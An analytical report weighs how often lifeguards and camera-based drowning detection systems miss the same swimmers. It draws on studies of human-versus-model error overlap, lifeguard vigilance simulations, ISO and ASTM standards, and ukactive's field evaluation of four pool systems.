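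In these results, more accurate models did not consistently make more human-like errors. In the 2020 experiments, classifiers that did better on ordinary photographs were no more consistent with people in their errors. Athreya and Malladi found only a weak link between accuracy and error consistency, and some companies whose best models failed like people also had equally accurate models that did not. They suggest that how a developer trains a model affects this more than the model's accuracy does. A pool operator therefore can't tell from a system's hit rate or age whether it will miss the same swimmers as a lifeguard.

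### Medical diagnoses and faces

People and models also compensate for each other's errors on tasks that depend on knowledge as well as eyesight. According to the Max Planck Society, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues collected over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five language models for more than 2,100 short written descriptions of patients, each with a known correct diagnosis. They then combined the answers to simulate groups of different sizes and kinds. Groups of models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians, but a person often knew the answer when the models failed. Adding a single model to a group of people improved the group's accuracy substantially, and groups with several people and several models did best.

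The benefit was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, and less clear for yes-or-no decisions. This may be because two doctors who are both wrong about a rare disease will often name different diseases, so agreement between them is a good sign that they are right. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong always agree. Whether a swimmer is drowning is a yes-or-no question, so the diagnosis result is less encouraging for pools than it first appears. The study also used written cases, not patients, and its best groups were much larger than one person and one model.

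Face recognition is closer to a lifeguard's decision, because the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo gave people 363 pairs of photographs that two face-recognition models, taken together, had judged wrongly, and 180 pairs that both had judged correctly. Three people judged each pair. In 237 of the models' errors, the models had failed to match photographs of the same person, and in the other 126 they had matched two different people.

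The overlap depended on the kind of error. People were more likely to miss a match when the models had missed it too, and more likely still when both models had missed it separately. But when the models wrongly matched two different people, the human judges made the same mistake only 4.8% of the time. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues calculated that having people check the 10% of pairs on which the models were least certain would raise accuracy from 93.5% by about three percentage points, mostly by correcting false matches.

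If missing a match between two photographs is like missing a drowning, and a false match is like a false alarm, then people and models would miss many of the same drownings, but people would easily reject the machine's false alarms. A lifeguard would then be a good check on a camera system, but a camera system would be a less useful check on a lifeguard. The analogy is loose, because a lifeguard has to watch many swimmers at once, while a person comparing photographs looks at only two images. The two models were also trained on the same collection of photographs, so the errors of a differently trained pair might overlap less with people's errors.

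### Forecasts

The clearest evidence against low overlap between human and model errors comes from forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares people's forecasts with those of two OpenAI language models on two sets of questions. The first, ForecastBench, covers future events such as movements in economic data, and its human forecasts came from experts. The second covers the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

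These figures interest Byun and Wilder because of a mathematical result about people who don't know exactly how good a model is. A person who knew how a model's errors related to their own could benefit from almost any new information in its predictions. Someone without that knowledge can be sure of benefiting if the model is at least somewhat informative and its errors are negatively correlated with theirs, so that the model tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high. If the errors are positively correlated, the model must be better or the person less reliable to guarantee a benefit, and increasingly so as the correlation rises. A lifeguard with a newly installed camera system is also unsure how good it is, although Byun and Wilder's proofs concern numerical estimates and investment decisions rather than alarms.

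They also tried to reduce the overlap by changing the models' instructions. Telling a model to predict the human forecasters' error and adjust in the opposite direction raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995. Telling it to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation there to 0.498. On the survey experiments, the same instruction lowered it to −0.338, the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of instructions and question sets. In that case, though, the model's predictions became less accurate, and combining them with the human forecasts reduced the average squared error by only about 6% compared with the human forecasts alone.

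The correlation of 0.963 may overstate how much experts and models overlook the same things. A forecast error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters. If an expert and a model both gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had overlooked anything the other could have supplied. The experts' average squared error on ForecastBench was also 0.514, while answering 50% every time would have scored no worse than 0.25. Something unusual about the questions or their scoring may therefore have inflated the correlation. The survey experiments show a more ordinary, mildly positive overlap in errors.

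Byun and Wilder compare a person working with a model to the same person alone, so they do not show whether a second person would help more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research that typically puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If that range applied to Byun and Wilder's questions, and the model and the second person were equally accurate, the model would be a much worse partner than the second person on ForecastBench and about as good on the survey experiments.

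### Models that fail like one another

There is much stronger evidence that models' errors overlap with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers the models might have seen during training were excluded. In an October 2026 study of AI oversight, models also correlated more with one another (0.60) than with people (0.41).

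Better models may share even more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for chance agreement. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and reports more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Both papers study language models answering written questions, and neither measures how much the models' errors overlap with people's.

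*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and illustrates how this limits groups of models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model reached 90.5%. A swimming pool doesn't need a vote, since any one system can sound the alarm, so a system may still help when most of the others are wrong. But a pool that installed two similar camera systems could not expect the second to catch many of the first one's misses.

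### Which tasks show low overlap

The errors of people and models overlap least where both have enough information but use it differently, as with line drawings and noisy photographs. They overlap more where the information is poor, as when two photographs of the same face look unalike or when a forecast concerns something nobody can yet know. This is an interpretation of studies that used different measures, and silhouettes fit it badly, since the overlap there ranges from slight to as high as that between people, depending on the model. It suggests that a camera system at a pool would help more with drownings that are visible but easy to overlook than with those hidden by glare or a crowd.

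None of these studies used a live scene or a deadline like that of a drowning. Participants knew that every picture, case or question needed an answer, and the item was already in front of them. Even in the experiments that showed pictures for a fifth of a second, people were looking at the right place when the picture appeared. A lifeguard has to find a drowning swimmer among dozens of others, usually after a long period without incident, and may miss the drowning by looking elsewhere. A fixed camera that covers the whole pool does not have that weakness, so its errors might overlap with a lifeguard's less than these experiments suggest. That depends on how many of the drownings that lifeguards miss were in plain view.

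## How lifeguards miss a drowning

In most cases where someone drowns while a lifeguard is on duty, Schwebel and colleagues write, anecdotal evidence suggests that the lifeguard did not notice the swimmer in trouble. There are four likely causes: lifeguards detect less as a watch goes on, they almost never see a drowning, they may have too many swimmers to follow, and some victims sink without struggling. These causes matter for the choice between a second lifeguard and a camera system, because a crowd that is too large for one lifeguard to follow will probably also be hard for a second, while one lifeguard's daydreaming does not affect the other.

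### Manikins on the pool floor

In the summer of 2001, the lifeguard-training company Jeff Ellis and Associates ran about 500 unannounced tests at more than 90 American pools. A tester put a manikin under water and timed how long the lifeguards took to spot it. They took 74 seconds on average, roughly as long as a submerged swimmer stays conscious by Tipton and Montgomery's estimate. They spotted the manikin within ten seconds in 9% of the tests and within thirty seconds in 43%, but took more than three minutes in 14%. Videotapes showed them scanning the water in the standard way, so some probably looked towards the manikin without noticing it.

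Poseidon Technologies, which makes a camera system for detecting drownings, commissioned these tests and had a commercial interest in showing that lifeguards overlook people. Lifeguards did better in a much larger set of tests. According to the Water Incident Research Hub's *Research Summary* (2023), a digest of about thirty lifeguard studies, Hunsucker and Davison analysed 15,737 observations recorded between 2005 and 2010, and 78% of the lifeguards detected a manikin within thirty seconds. Different pools, training or test procedures could explain the gap between 43% and 78%. Both sets of tests used a motionless manikin, so they measure only how well lifeguards detect a person after any struggle has ended. They also don't show why some lifeguards took so long.

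### A simulated hour on watch

Sharpe and colleagues built their simulation to separate some of the causes. They tested ten experienced lifeguards, averaging just over nine years' work, ten novices with at most three months' experience, and ten people who had never been lifeguards. Each person watched nine one-hour animations of a pool on a large screen, one a day. The pool held 16, 32 or 48 swimmers, and each hour included eleven passive drownings lasting 10, 30 or 90 seconds. The table gives the hit rates of both groups of lifeguards.

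| Group and length of drowning | 16 swimmers | 32 swimmers | 48 swimmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, 10 seconds | 74% | 37% | 15% |
| Experienced, 30 seconds | 77% | 45% | 23% |
| Experienced, 90 seconds | 87% | 56% | 35% |
| Novice, 10 seconds | 65% | 5% | 1% |
| Novice, 30 seconds | 70% | 14% | 5% |
| Novice, 90 seconds | 75% | 22% | 8% |

The 1% in the table is one drowning out of the 110 that the ten novices watched in that condition. People with no lifeguarding experience did about as well as the novices, which suggests that a certification course does little to teach people to spot a drowning.

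Several features of the study limit how well these figures apply to real pools. Each group had only ten people, and Sharpe and colleagues advise caution about the finer comparisons. The animated swimmers moved at random and never splashed or called out. A real victim would stay on the bottom instead of resurfacing as the simulated ones did, which would give the lifeguard more time, so a miss in the simulation would not necessarily mean a death in a real pool.

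The drownings also happened every five minutes, in the same places and the same order, in all nine animations. Participants may have learned some of the locations over nine days, which would raise their hit rates. The fixed order makes it hard to separate the effect of time from differences between the drownings, since a drowning late in the hour might have been harder to see whenever it occurred. Experienced lifeguards briefly did better on the fifth drowning, 25 minutes in, and Sharpe and colleagues suggest that it may have been easier to recognise.

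In *Beyond certification*, Sharpe, Smith and colleagues tested whether results from the animation carry over to real swimmers. They filmed 16 people in a pool, three of them lifeguards who acted out drownings by floating face down for 30 seconds. Sixteen experienced lifeguards and 16 people with no experience watched this film and a matching half-hour animation, each with six drownings. Participants caught 66% of the drownings in the animation and 58% of those in the film. Across both, the lifeguards caught 78% and the others 45%. The animation therefore seems a little easier than a filmed pool, but it ranks people in the same order. Both versions showed only 16 swimmers, so the comparison doesn't test whether the much lower hit rates in the crowded animations carry over to real pools.

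### Too many swimmers

Crowding reduced detection the most in the 2023 simulation. Increasing the number of swimmers from 16 to 48 lowered the experienced lifeguards' hit rate by 52 to 59 percentage points, depending on how fast the victim sank. Shortening the drowning from 90 seconds to 10 lowered it by 13 to 20 points.

Time on watch reduced detection less than crowding did. With 16 swimmers, the experienced lifeguards missed between 13% and 26% of drownings over the whole hour for all reasons combined, so tiredness can't have caused more misses than that. Detection began to fall after five minutes in the busier pools and after 35 minutes in the quiet one, so part of the loss from crowding came from an earlier decline. A lifeguard would need a break every few minutes to avoid that part of the loss.

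The Royal Life Saving Society UK has suggested moving lifeguards between positions every 15, 20 or 30 minutes, and Sharpe and colleagues say their data tentatively support this. But rotation doesn't reduce the number of swimmers, and a rested lifeguard may still have 48 to watch. Dividing the water between two lifeguards gives each fewer swimmers, which is one reason to do it. Published guidance recommends ratios of 25, 30 or 40 swimmers to one lifeguard, but in the simulation, experienced lifeguards watching 32 swimmers caught between 37% and 56% of drownings.

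Misses and false alarms both rose with the number of swimmers, so crowding had made participants worse at telling a drowning swimmer from the others. If it had only made them more reluctant to report a drowning, false alarms would have fallen.

### Decline over time

People get worse at detecting things during a long watch. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s are the classic work on this decline, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. According to the *overload* account, watching takes continuous effort and uses up a limited supply of attention, so performance should fall fastest when the task is hardest. According to the *underload* account, watching is so dull that the mind wanders, so performance should suffer most when little is happening.

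After each hour, Sharpe and colleagues asked participants to rate how mentally demanding it had been, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 36 with 16 swimmers, 90 with 32 and 95 with 48. Participants detected fewer drownings in the conditions they rated more demanding, which Sharpe and colleagues take as support for the overload account.

Overload explains the misses in a quiet pool less well. With 16 swimmers, the experienced lifeguards rated the demand at about 10 or below, yet they still missed up to a quarter of the drownings, and participants as a whole began to perform worse after 35 minutes. People who find a task that easy are unlikely to be overloaded, and Sharpe and colleagues allow that the length of the watch may itself have caused lapses. Perhaps underload explains more of the misses in a quiet pool, while overload explains most of those in a crowded one.

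*Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour* (Sharpe and Smith, 2024) used the same animation with more people. It tracked the eyes of 108 working lifeguards as they watched 32 swimmers for an hour, with each drowning lasting 30 seconds. The 20 most experienced, who had all worked for more than 100 months, showed no significant decline until the seventh drowning, 35 minutes in. The 47 lifeguards in the middle group did worse from the second drowning onwards. The 41 novices, who had worked for a year or less, had a hit rate of 27% at the start and caught nothing from the sixth drowning onwards.

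All three groups looked at fewer separate points as the hour went on. The experienced lifeguards' gaze began to change at least ten minutes before their detection fell, so a change in eye movements does not necessarily mean more misses. Sharpe and Smith write that experienced lifeguards rested their eyes on each point for longer than novices did, but the averages they report show the reverse (2.5 seconds for experienced lifeguards and 3.2 for novices), so that result is unreliable. They did not record false alarms, so they cannot rule out that some of the experienced lifeguards' advantage came from a greater readiness to respond.

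In *Lifeguard training sharpens brain dynamics in novices during drowning detection*, Cahart, Smith and colleagues looked for the decline's causes in the brain. They scanned 18 lifeguards and 16 other people during a half-hour version of the task with 48 swimmers, in which drownings occurred at irregular intervals. The two groups differed in how much of the time certain brain networks were dominant, including networks that support attention and one that researchers associate with mind-wandering. These differences are compatible with both accounts of the decline.

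### A rare event

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears, an effect best known from work on visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. The lifeguard simulations can't measure this effect because drownings are so frequent in them. At the 2023 simulation's rate, a lifeguard would see 11,000 drownings in 1,000 hours of work, while a real lifeguard may never see one.

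For this reason, the simulated hit rates are probably too high. Participants also knew they were looking for drownings, whereas a lifeguard on an ordinary afternoon has good reason to think that a child lying face down is playing. In other ways, the simulation is harder than a real pool, where parents and other swimmers may shout for help and the lifeguard knows that someone's life is at stake. The size of the net effect is unknown.

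One remedy is to stage drownings so that lifeguards encounter them more often. WIRH summarises a study by Schwebel and others in which pools audited their lifeguards with simulated drownings. The audits seemed to improve surveillance, but the researchers followed the effect for only a month. Corbett and Munneke's mammogram results suggest that rarity may also reduce how much a second person contributes.

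### Victims who sink without struggling

In *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims*, passive drownings drew fewer but quicker responses than active ones. WIRH describes a similar difference in speed in a later experiment with 45 staged clips, where participants took about four seconds to respond to passive drownings and five to active ones. Watchers may respond more slowly to active drownings because a struggling swimmer can look like someone playing, while a swimmer slipping under is clearly in trouble to anyone who looks. If so, the main difficulty with passive victims would be finding them.

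Recognition also matters. In another experiment that WIRH summarises, lifeguards and other people watched clips that cut out during the action, then tried to identify any swimmer in distress. The lifeguards identified 67% of the victims and the others 36%. The researchers suggested that the lifeguards' advantage came less from where they looked than from how well they interpreted a drowning swimmer once they were looking at one.

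The 2023 simulation used only passive drownings, so it can't show how much harder they are to spot than active ones. Sharpe and colleagues chose them to avoid testing how well participants remembered the particular signs of struggle that lifeguards learn to look for. Sharpe and Smith did track lifeguards' eyes, but they don't report how often the lifeguards had looked at the swimmers they missed, which would separate failures to find a victim from failures to recognise one.

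### Scanning by the clock

The 10:20 rule is meant to help lifeguards miss fewer victims. Jeff Ellis and Associates, the company behind the manikin tests, devised it, and the Royal Life Saving Society UK included a section on it in its pool lifeguard course until July 2023. When Smith and colleagues tested the rule's ten-second scan, lifeguards detected 53% of the hazards when told to follow it and 50% when they scanned as they liked, which was not a statistically significant difference.

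The lifeguards could not follow the rule, so the experiment can't show whether following it would work. Smith and colleagues divided the pool into 15 areas, each about as wide as a fist held at arm's length. Nobody looked directly at all 15 in any ten-second period, with or without the instruction. In the sample periods that the researchers examined closely, the average lifeguard looked at around two fifths of them.

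The instruction to scan every ten seconds may even have done slight harm. Lifeguards following it detected 9 percentage points fewer hazards in the last third of the film than in the middle third, while those scanning naturally showed no significant decline. Lifeguards who covered more of the pool also detected more hazards when they scanned naturally (a correlation of 0.41), but coverage and detection were unrelated when they tried to scan every ten seconds. Wide coverage may therefore help only when lifeguards search in their own way, though a correlation among 25 people is weak evidence for that.

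These percentages are detection rates for hazards in general, not for drownings. The two films contained 35 and 45 hazards, and most were things like a swimmer hanging on a lane rope or diving in an unsafe place. Lifeguards who overlook half of such incidents may notice more than half of drownings.

### Better and worse watchers

The lifeguards in that experiment differed widely. In the ten-second condition, one detected 26% of the hazards and another detected all of them. *Changes in Lifeguards’ Hazard Detection and Eye Movements with Experience* (Smith, Long and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar spread among beach lifeguards. Its analysis covered 39 British lifeguards who watched 20-minute films of a real beach with about 70 people on it. On one film, the 19 experienced lifeguards reported an average of 21.5 hazards with a standard deviation of 11.4, so counts of 10 and 33 would both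 have been ordinary.

The 20 lifeguards in their first season reported fewer hazards than the experienced ones, and they did no better at the end of the season than at the beginning. Their eye movements did not differ from those of the experienced group. Some of the variation in reports may reflect judgement rather than eyesight, since one lifeguard may consider a colleague turning away from the sea worth reporting and another may not.

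In *Cognition and lifeguard detection performance*, Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave 111 people the drowning simulation and tests of *working memory*, the ability to keep a small amount of information in mind while using it. People with greater working memory capacity detected more drownings, and their performance declined less over time.

Sharpe and colleagues tried a training method based on that result in the second part of *Beyond certification*. They randomly assigned 48 working lifeguards to four weeks of memory exercises, four weeks of practice at spotting animated drownings, or no training, and tested everyone on the filmed pool afterwards. The group that practised spotting drownings caught 88% of those in the test, compared with 53% for the memory group and 58% for the untrained group. The practice took only half an hour a week, and the trainer gave no advice on how to scan.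 After each clip, the trainer replayed any drowning that people had missed and told them where and when it happened.

The trained lifeguards still did worse later in the half-hour. The film had the same layout and drowning locations as the animation, which may have helped them because they had spent four weeks watching animated drownings. Only nine of the 16 trained lifeguards returned two weeks later, and they had kept most of the improvement.

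### Whether two lifeguards miss the same swimmer

Two lifeguards watching the same water face the same crowd, so their misses overlap. The hit rates in the 2023 simulation allow a rough estimate of how much. The estimate assumes that a pool's drownings are spread evenly over the nine combinations of crowd size and drowning length. It also assumes that two experienced lifeguards each have their group's average hit rate in every combination, and that their misses within each combination are unrelated.

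Two experienced lifeguards would then each miss about 50% of drownings, and both would miss the same 31%, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. The error correlation would be about 0.23. Two novices would each miss 71% and both miss the same 58%, a correlation of about 0.41. Novices' misses overlap more because crowding affects novices more. They do nearly as well as experienced lifeguards with 16 swimmers but miss almost every drowning with 48.

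The true correlation could be higher, because this calculation leaves out differences between individual drownings and any decline that affects both lifeguards at once. It would be lower if drownings happened mostly in pools of one size, because crowd size would vary less. The estimate of 0.23 is still above 0.125, the correlation at which, in Radpour's laboratory example, a weaker model with uncorrelated errors becomes a better partner than a second person. A camera system that also did worse in crowds would share some of the lifeguards' misses and lose part of that advantage.

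Two lifeguards can also miss the same drownings because their performance declines over time. In the experiment by Sharpe and Smith, all 41 novices missed the same last six drownings, so adding more novices would not have helped after the first half-hour. Sharpe and Smith suggest pairing experienced lifeguards with less experienced ones. On the figures from the 2023 simulation, an experienced lifeguard who misses 50% of drownings alone would miss 42% with a novice partner and 31% with an equally experienced one. Starting the two watches half an hour apart might also help, because one lifeguard would be fresh when the other was tiring. Mind-wandering should cause fewer shared misses than crowding or tiredness, since two people's thoughts are unlikely to drift at the same moment.

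There is less evidence about the other conditions that two lifeguards share. WIRH cites a review by the United States Lifeguard Standards Coalition that lists heat, humidity, noise, dehydration and long periods of supervision among the conditions that impair detection. Any of these would affect everyone at a pool on the same afternoon. WIRH's digest also includes two studies of time of day, each with no more than five people. Lifeguards scanned less often later in the day in one study and more often in the other. An analysis of ocean lifeguards' records found that 64% of rescues happened between one and four in the afternoon. If beaches are also hottest and busiest then, swimmers get into trouble most often when conditions most impair all the lifeguards.

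Glare, or a raft or slide that blocks the view, may affect two lifeguards differently if they sit on opposite sides of a pool, so separating them is a simple way to reduce the overlap in what they miss. Different backgrounds might also help. In an experiment with 15 lifeguards that WIRH summarises, those who worked in the surf responded more often to rip currents and glare than those from pools did. The wide spread in scores doesn't show whether lifeguards notice different hazards, because someone who reports 33 hazards may have seen all ten that a colleague reported, or only a few.

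Researchers could use public data to measure how often two people miss the same drownings. Sharpe and colleagues showed all 30 of their participants the same drownings, and Sharpe and Smith did the same with 108 lifeguards. Both data sets are public, but the papers report only group results, not which drownings any two people both missed. The 108 lifeguards alone would provide 5,778 pairs, enough to compare pairs of novices, pairs of experienced lifeguards and mixed pairs. In one respect, the measured overlap would be a minimum for a real pool, because each participant sat alone in a quiet, darkened room, without the heat, noise and glare that two lifeguards share.

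## How a camera system detects a drowning in a pool

In the simulations, crowding lowered lifeguards' hit rates more than anything else, and time on watch lowered them further. Software does not get tired, but it can lose track of a swimmer in a crowd. Each step between the camera image and the alarm can fail in its own way, and these failures determine which drownings the software misses.

### From image to alarm

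The cameras are mounted in the pool walls below the waterline, on the ceiling, or both. ukactive's *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), an evaluation from the British trade body for gyms and leisure centres, covers four 25-metre pools, each with a different product. Two had only underwater cameras, one had only overhead cameras, and one had eleven underwater and two overhead. An underwater camera looks across the pool at the swimmers' level, so one swimmer can easily hide another. One lifeguard also told ukactive that children like to block these cameras. An overhead camera separates people who would overlap from the side, but it has to look through a surface that splashes and reflects light. Poseidon's overhead units compare images from an infrared camera and an ordinary one. Its maker adds underwater cameras where a pool is deeper than 2.5 metres.

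Software then has to find every swimmer in each image. Lynxight's *Do AI Drowning Detection Systems Work in Crowded Pools?*, a marketing article from a company that sells overhead systems, explains how this goes wrong in a busy pool. People standing close together can merge into one shape, so the software no longer detects a motionless child in the middle as a separate swimmer. Bubbles hide the outline of a body below the surface, and low sun or a moving shadow changes the brightness of the water. Lynxight's remedy is to cover every part of the pool from at least two angles. The software can also mistake other things for a body, and lifeguards in ukactive's survey complained of alarms for the black lines on the pool floor.

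The next step is tracking, which links each swimmer in one image to the same swimmer in the next. A system needs tracking to measure how long someone has been under water, because it must match the shape on the floor now to the person who went under 20 seconds ago. The track can break when another swimmer passes in front, and the software then has to recognise the hidden swimmer when they reappear. If it fails, it may treat them as a new arrival and restart the count. With a 30-second limit, a count that restarted after 20 seconds would delay the alarm until 50 seconds after the swimmer went under.

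The software then checks each track for signs of drowning, using either a fixed rule or a classifier trained on examples. A system developed in Eindhoven raises an alarm when someone stays under water too long or stops moving forward, according to Swimmer's Daily, a swimming news site. Lynxight describes a classifier that scores each swimmer's movements against learned patterns, including the silent, involuntary movements of a person in the first stages of drowning. Both approaches have trouble with harmless behaviour that looks like drowning on camera, such as diving or holding one's breath. Lifeguards told ukactive that slow swimmers and people standing still also set off alarms.

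Finally, the alarm has to reach someone who can act on it. Depending on the product, it may go to a smartwatch, a poolside screen or a radio, usually with the swimmer's location. A watch out of range or a frozen screen would stop a correct alarm from reaching the lifeguard, and one lifeguard told ukactive that the system at their pool often froze.

### A still body or an early sign of trouble

Older systems look mainly for a motionless body on the pool floor. A still body stands out fairly well against a pale floor, and a short delay before the alarm keeps people who touch the bottom and come up again from triggering it. A longer delay reduces false alarms but makes the system slower to report a drowning. A swimmer who rests on the bottom for eight seconds would trigger a system with a five-second delay but not one with a fifteen-second delay.

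Newer systems are also designed to detect the struggle or the moment of sinking. This gives the lifeguard more time, but a person starting to drown is much easier to mistake for a playing child than a body on the pool floor is, so early detection usually causes more false alarms.

The international standards for the two approaches show how their timing differs. ISO 20380, the current standard, covers still bodies, and the draft ISO 20288 covers earlier signs. The table applies the slowest alarm each standard permits to three drownings. It assumes that a sinking swimmer takes five seconds to reach the floor and ignores the draft's tolerance of five seconds either way.

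| Drowning | Still-body alarm (ISO 20380) | Early-sign alarm (draft ISO 20288) |
|---|---|---|
| Struggles for 94 seconds, then sinks | After 114 seconds | After 45 seconds |
| Sinks at once without struggling | After 20 seconds | After 30 seconds |
| Floats face down at the surface | No alarm required | After 45 seconds |

The early-sign system has a large advantage when the struggle is long, and it is the only one that has to detect a floating swimmer. But in a passive drowning, the still-body system can be faster. Its alarm would come 20 seconds after the swimmer went under, and a lifeguard who needed another 20 seconds to get there would arrive at 40 seconds, well before the 75 seconds at which Tipton and Montgomery estimate that a submerged person loses consciousness. The still-body system's design therefore does not make it too late, provided the lifeguard responds at once.

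### What the standards test

ISO's *Public swimming pools* (ISO 20380, 2017) defines a detection as recognising a stationary solid mass that remains fully immersed on the bottom. The alarm must sound within 15 seconds of the body coming to rest, and staff must not be able to change that delay. To test a system, staff lower a dummy into a pool with no swimmers and move it between the squares of a grid that covers the floor. The dummy is between 65 centimetres and a metre long and wears a dark one-piece swimsuit. The system passes if it detects the dummy in at least 80% of positions.

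A separate test checks for false alarms when people are standing. A swimmer stands still for up to 40 seconds at each of five points in shallow water, and the system may raise an alarm at no more than two of them. In normal use, it may average no more than five false alarms a day in each pool. The standard requires a test with the dummy every morning and the full test every six months. It does not cover people floating at or just below the surface. It allows a pool to reduce human monitoring because of the system only if a robust risk assessment shows that this is safe. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it unchanged.

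The limit of five false alarms a day can allow more than five unnecessary alarms, because ISO counts an alarm as false only if there was no stationary mass on the bottom. A boy lying still on the floor as a game would be a correct detection under the standard, although a lifeguard would call it a false alarm. The limit also doesn't apply during activities such as aqua-aerobics and sessions with inflatables. Even at five a day, a pool that opened every day and had one drowning every five years could have about 9,000 false alarms for each drowning and still comply.

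Germany has a supplementary guideline with a harder test. According to ukactive, it requires a 90% detection rate with swimmers in the pool, and the test uses a more lifelike dummy or a real person, with a swimsuit that contrasts as little as possible with the pool. It allows the system more time than ISO does, partly because a shorter delay may cause more false alarms. According to the guideline, the extra seconds do not worsen a drowning person's outlook.

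ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), the December 2025 draft of ISO 20288, defines three behaviours. The first is a struggle, in which the swimmer's head goes under at least three times within 45 seconds, for at least 20 seconds in total. The second is a submersion without struggle, in which the swimmer stays under for 30 seconds. The third is floating face down without moving for 45 seconds. In each case the swimmer must also stay within a few metres of the same spot. Testers divide the pool into four-metre squares and have a trained person or a mannequin act out one behaviour in each. To pass, a system must detect at least 80% overall and at least 60% of each behaviour. It may average up to 15 false notifications a day in each pool, three times the limit for still bodies.

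A 25-metre pool may have only 24 squares, so a system would need to pass 20 of them. A system with a true hit rate of 70% would do that by luck about one time in nine. The people acting out the behaviours follow the draft's definitions, but real victims may not. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens, whose paper is in the draft's bibliography, observed struggles that ended after a few seconds, which would not meet the draft's definition of a struggle.

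Home pools have a separate American standard, F3698, because ISO 20380 excludes them. *Standard Specification for Computer-vision Drowning Detection Systems for Residential Swimming Pools* (2024), from the standards body ASTM International, covers systems that signal within 30 seconds that a person is drowning or showing drowning behaviour. The group drafting the standard discussed 30 seconds as the maximum after hearing from doctors, according to a meeting summary from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2020). Daley (2024), in ASTM's own magazine, adds that the standard also deals with poor visibility, and describes the systems as a supplement to fences and constant supervision. A home pool has no lifeguard, so the alarm has to alert someone who may be indoors.

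### Four systems in four pools

ukactive ran its evaluation in 2019 with money from Sport England, a public body that funds sport. Representatives of the four manufacturers sat on the advisory group, and ukactive agreed not to publish results for individual products. It tested each system with the ISO dummy and with a lifelike dummy the size of an eight-year-old, in an empty pool and then with at least ten swimmers in the water. It allowed 30 seconds for an alarm before recording a miss.

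| Test | Dummy positions | Alarm within 15 seconds | Alarm within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO dummy, empty pool | 192 | 70% | 84% |
| ISO dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 41% | 82% |
| Child-sized dummy, empty pool | 192 | 69% | 85% |
| Child-sized dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 33% | 66% |

With swimmers in the pool, alarms came later for both dummies, and the hit rate for the child-sized one fell by about 19 percentage points. Results also varied widely between products. In the tests with the ISO dummy and swimmers, the best system detected every position within 30 seconds and the worst detected only 46%, so the averages are a poor guide to how well a system would work in any one pool.

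The four systems detected only 46% of positions in an empty pool under the ISO test, which requires the alarm to come within two seconds of the system's fixed delay. Most failures were alarms that came too early, which is hardly a problem in a real drowning. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy stopped moving, so the timing was approximate. When alarms could be up to five seconds early or late, the rate rose to 80%.

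The systems did worse on slopes and in corners. With swimmers in the pool, they detected the ISO dummy in 9 of 16 corner positions and the child-sized dummy in 25 of 64. Some operators told ukactive they had bought a system partly to see into blind spots such as corners.

ukactive also varied the child-sized dummy's skin tone and swimwear, because the ISO standard sets no skin colour for the dummy and allows only a dark swimsuit. In the test with swimmers, the systems detected the dark dummy in dark trunks in 92% of positions and the light dummy in light trunks in only 46%. In the empty pool, the light dummy did slightly better. ukactive concluded that neither factor made a consistent difference, but each combination had only 24 positions in the live test, and the dark dummy was a light one in dark clothing. The result is too weak to show that the systems work equally well for everyone, and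 some lifeguards in the survey named dark skin tones as a cause of false alarms.

In the two sets of unannounced manikin drills, lifeguards spotted the manikin within 30 seconds 43% and 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for the cameras with swimmers present. The average camera system therefore seems about as good at detecting a still body under water as the lifeguards in the better set of drills. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the cameras, because ten swimmers is a quiet session. British guidance suggests starting from three square metres of water per person, which would allow about 140 people in a pool of 25 by 17 metres.

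The evaluation did not measure false alarms over weeks of ordinary use. ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021), a shorter summary of the work, reports that testers saw a small number of false alarms during their visits. The lifeguard survey suggests a larger problem. Of the more than 6,000 respondents, 540 had worked with a detection system, and 64% of these agreed that there were too many false alarms. ukactive also planned to analyse the results of the tests that pools must run every six months, but too few pools had records. Staff at some pools could not remember anyone carrying out the full test.

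### Makers' figures and credited rescues

The most prominent performance figure for a current product is 95%, which Fluidra, a pool equipment company, publishes as the system's "validated effectiveness", according to Lynxight's article. The article does not say who validated the figure, how many events the test included or how many people were in the pool. It sensibly warns operators that a detection rate published without its test conditions describes performance in a test, not at their site.

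The article's other main claim comes from BlueFit, which uses Lynxight in more than 50 pools. BlueFit says that experienced lifeguards who were actively looking for a submerged person detected less than half of what the system did. This is hard to assess without the number of trials or the rate of false alarms. The claim also omits whether the lifeguards detected cases that the system missed, which matters most when combining the two. Lynxight reports two or three alerts a day in each pool, which would be below ISO's limit for still-body systems, but it regards any alert about a person as the system working properly, so this figure is not a count of false alarms.

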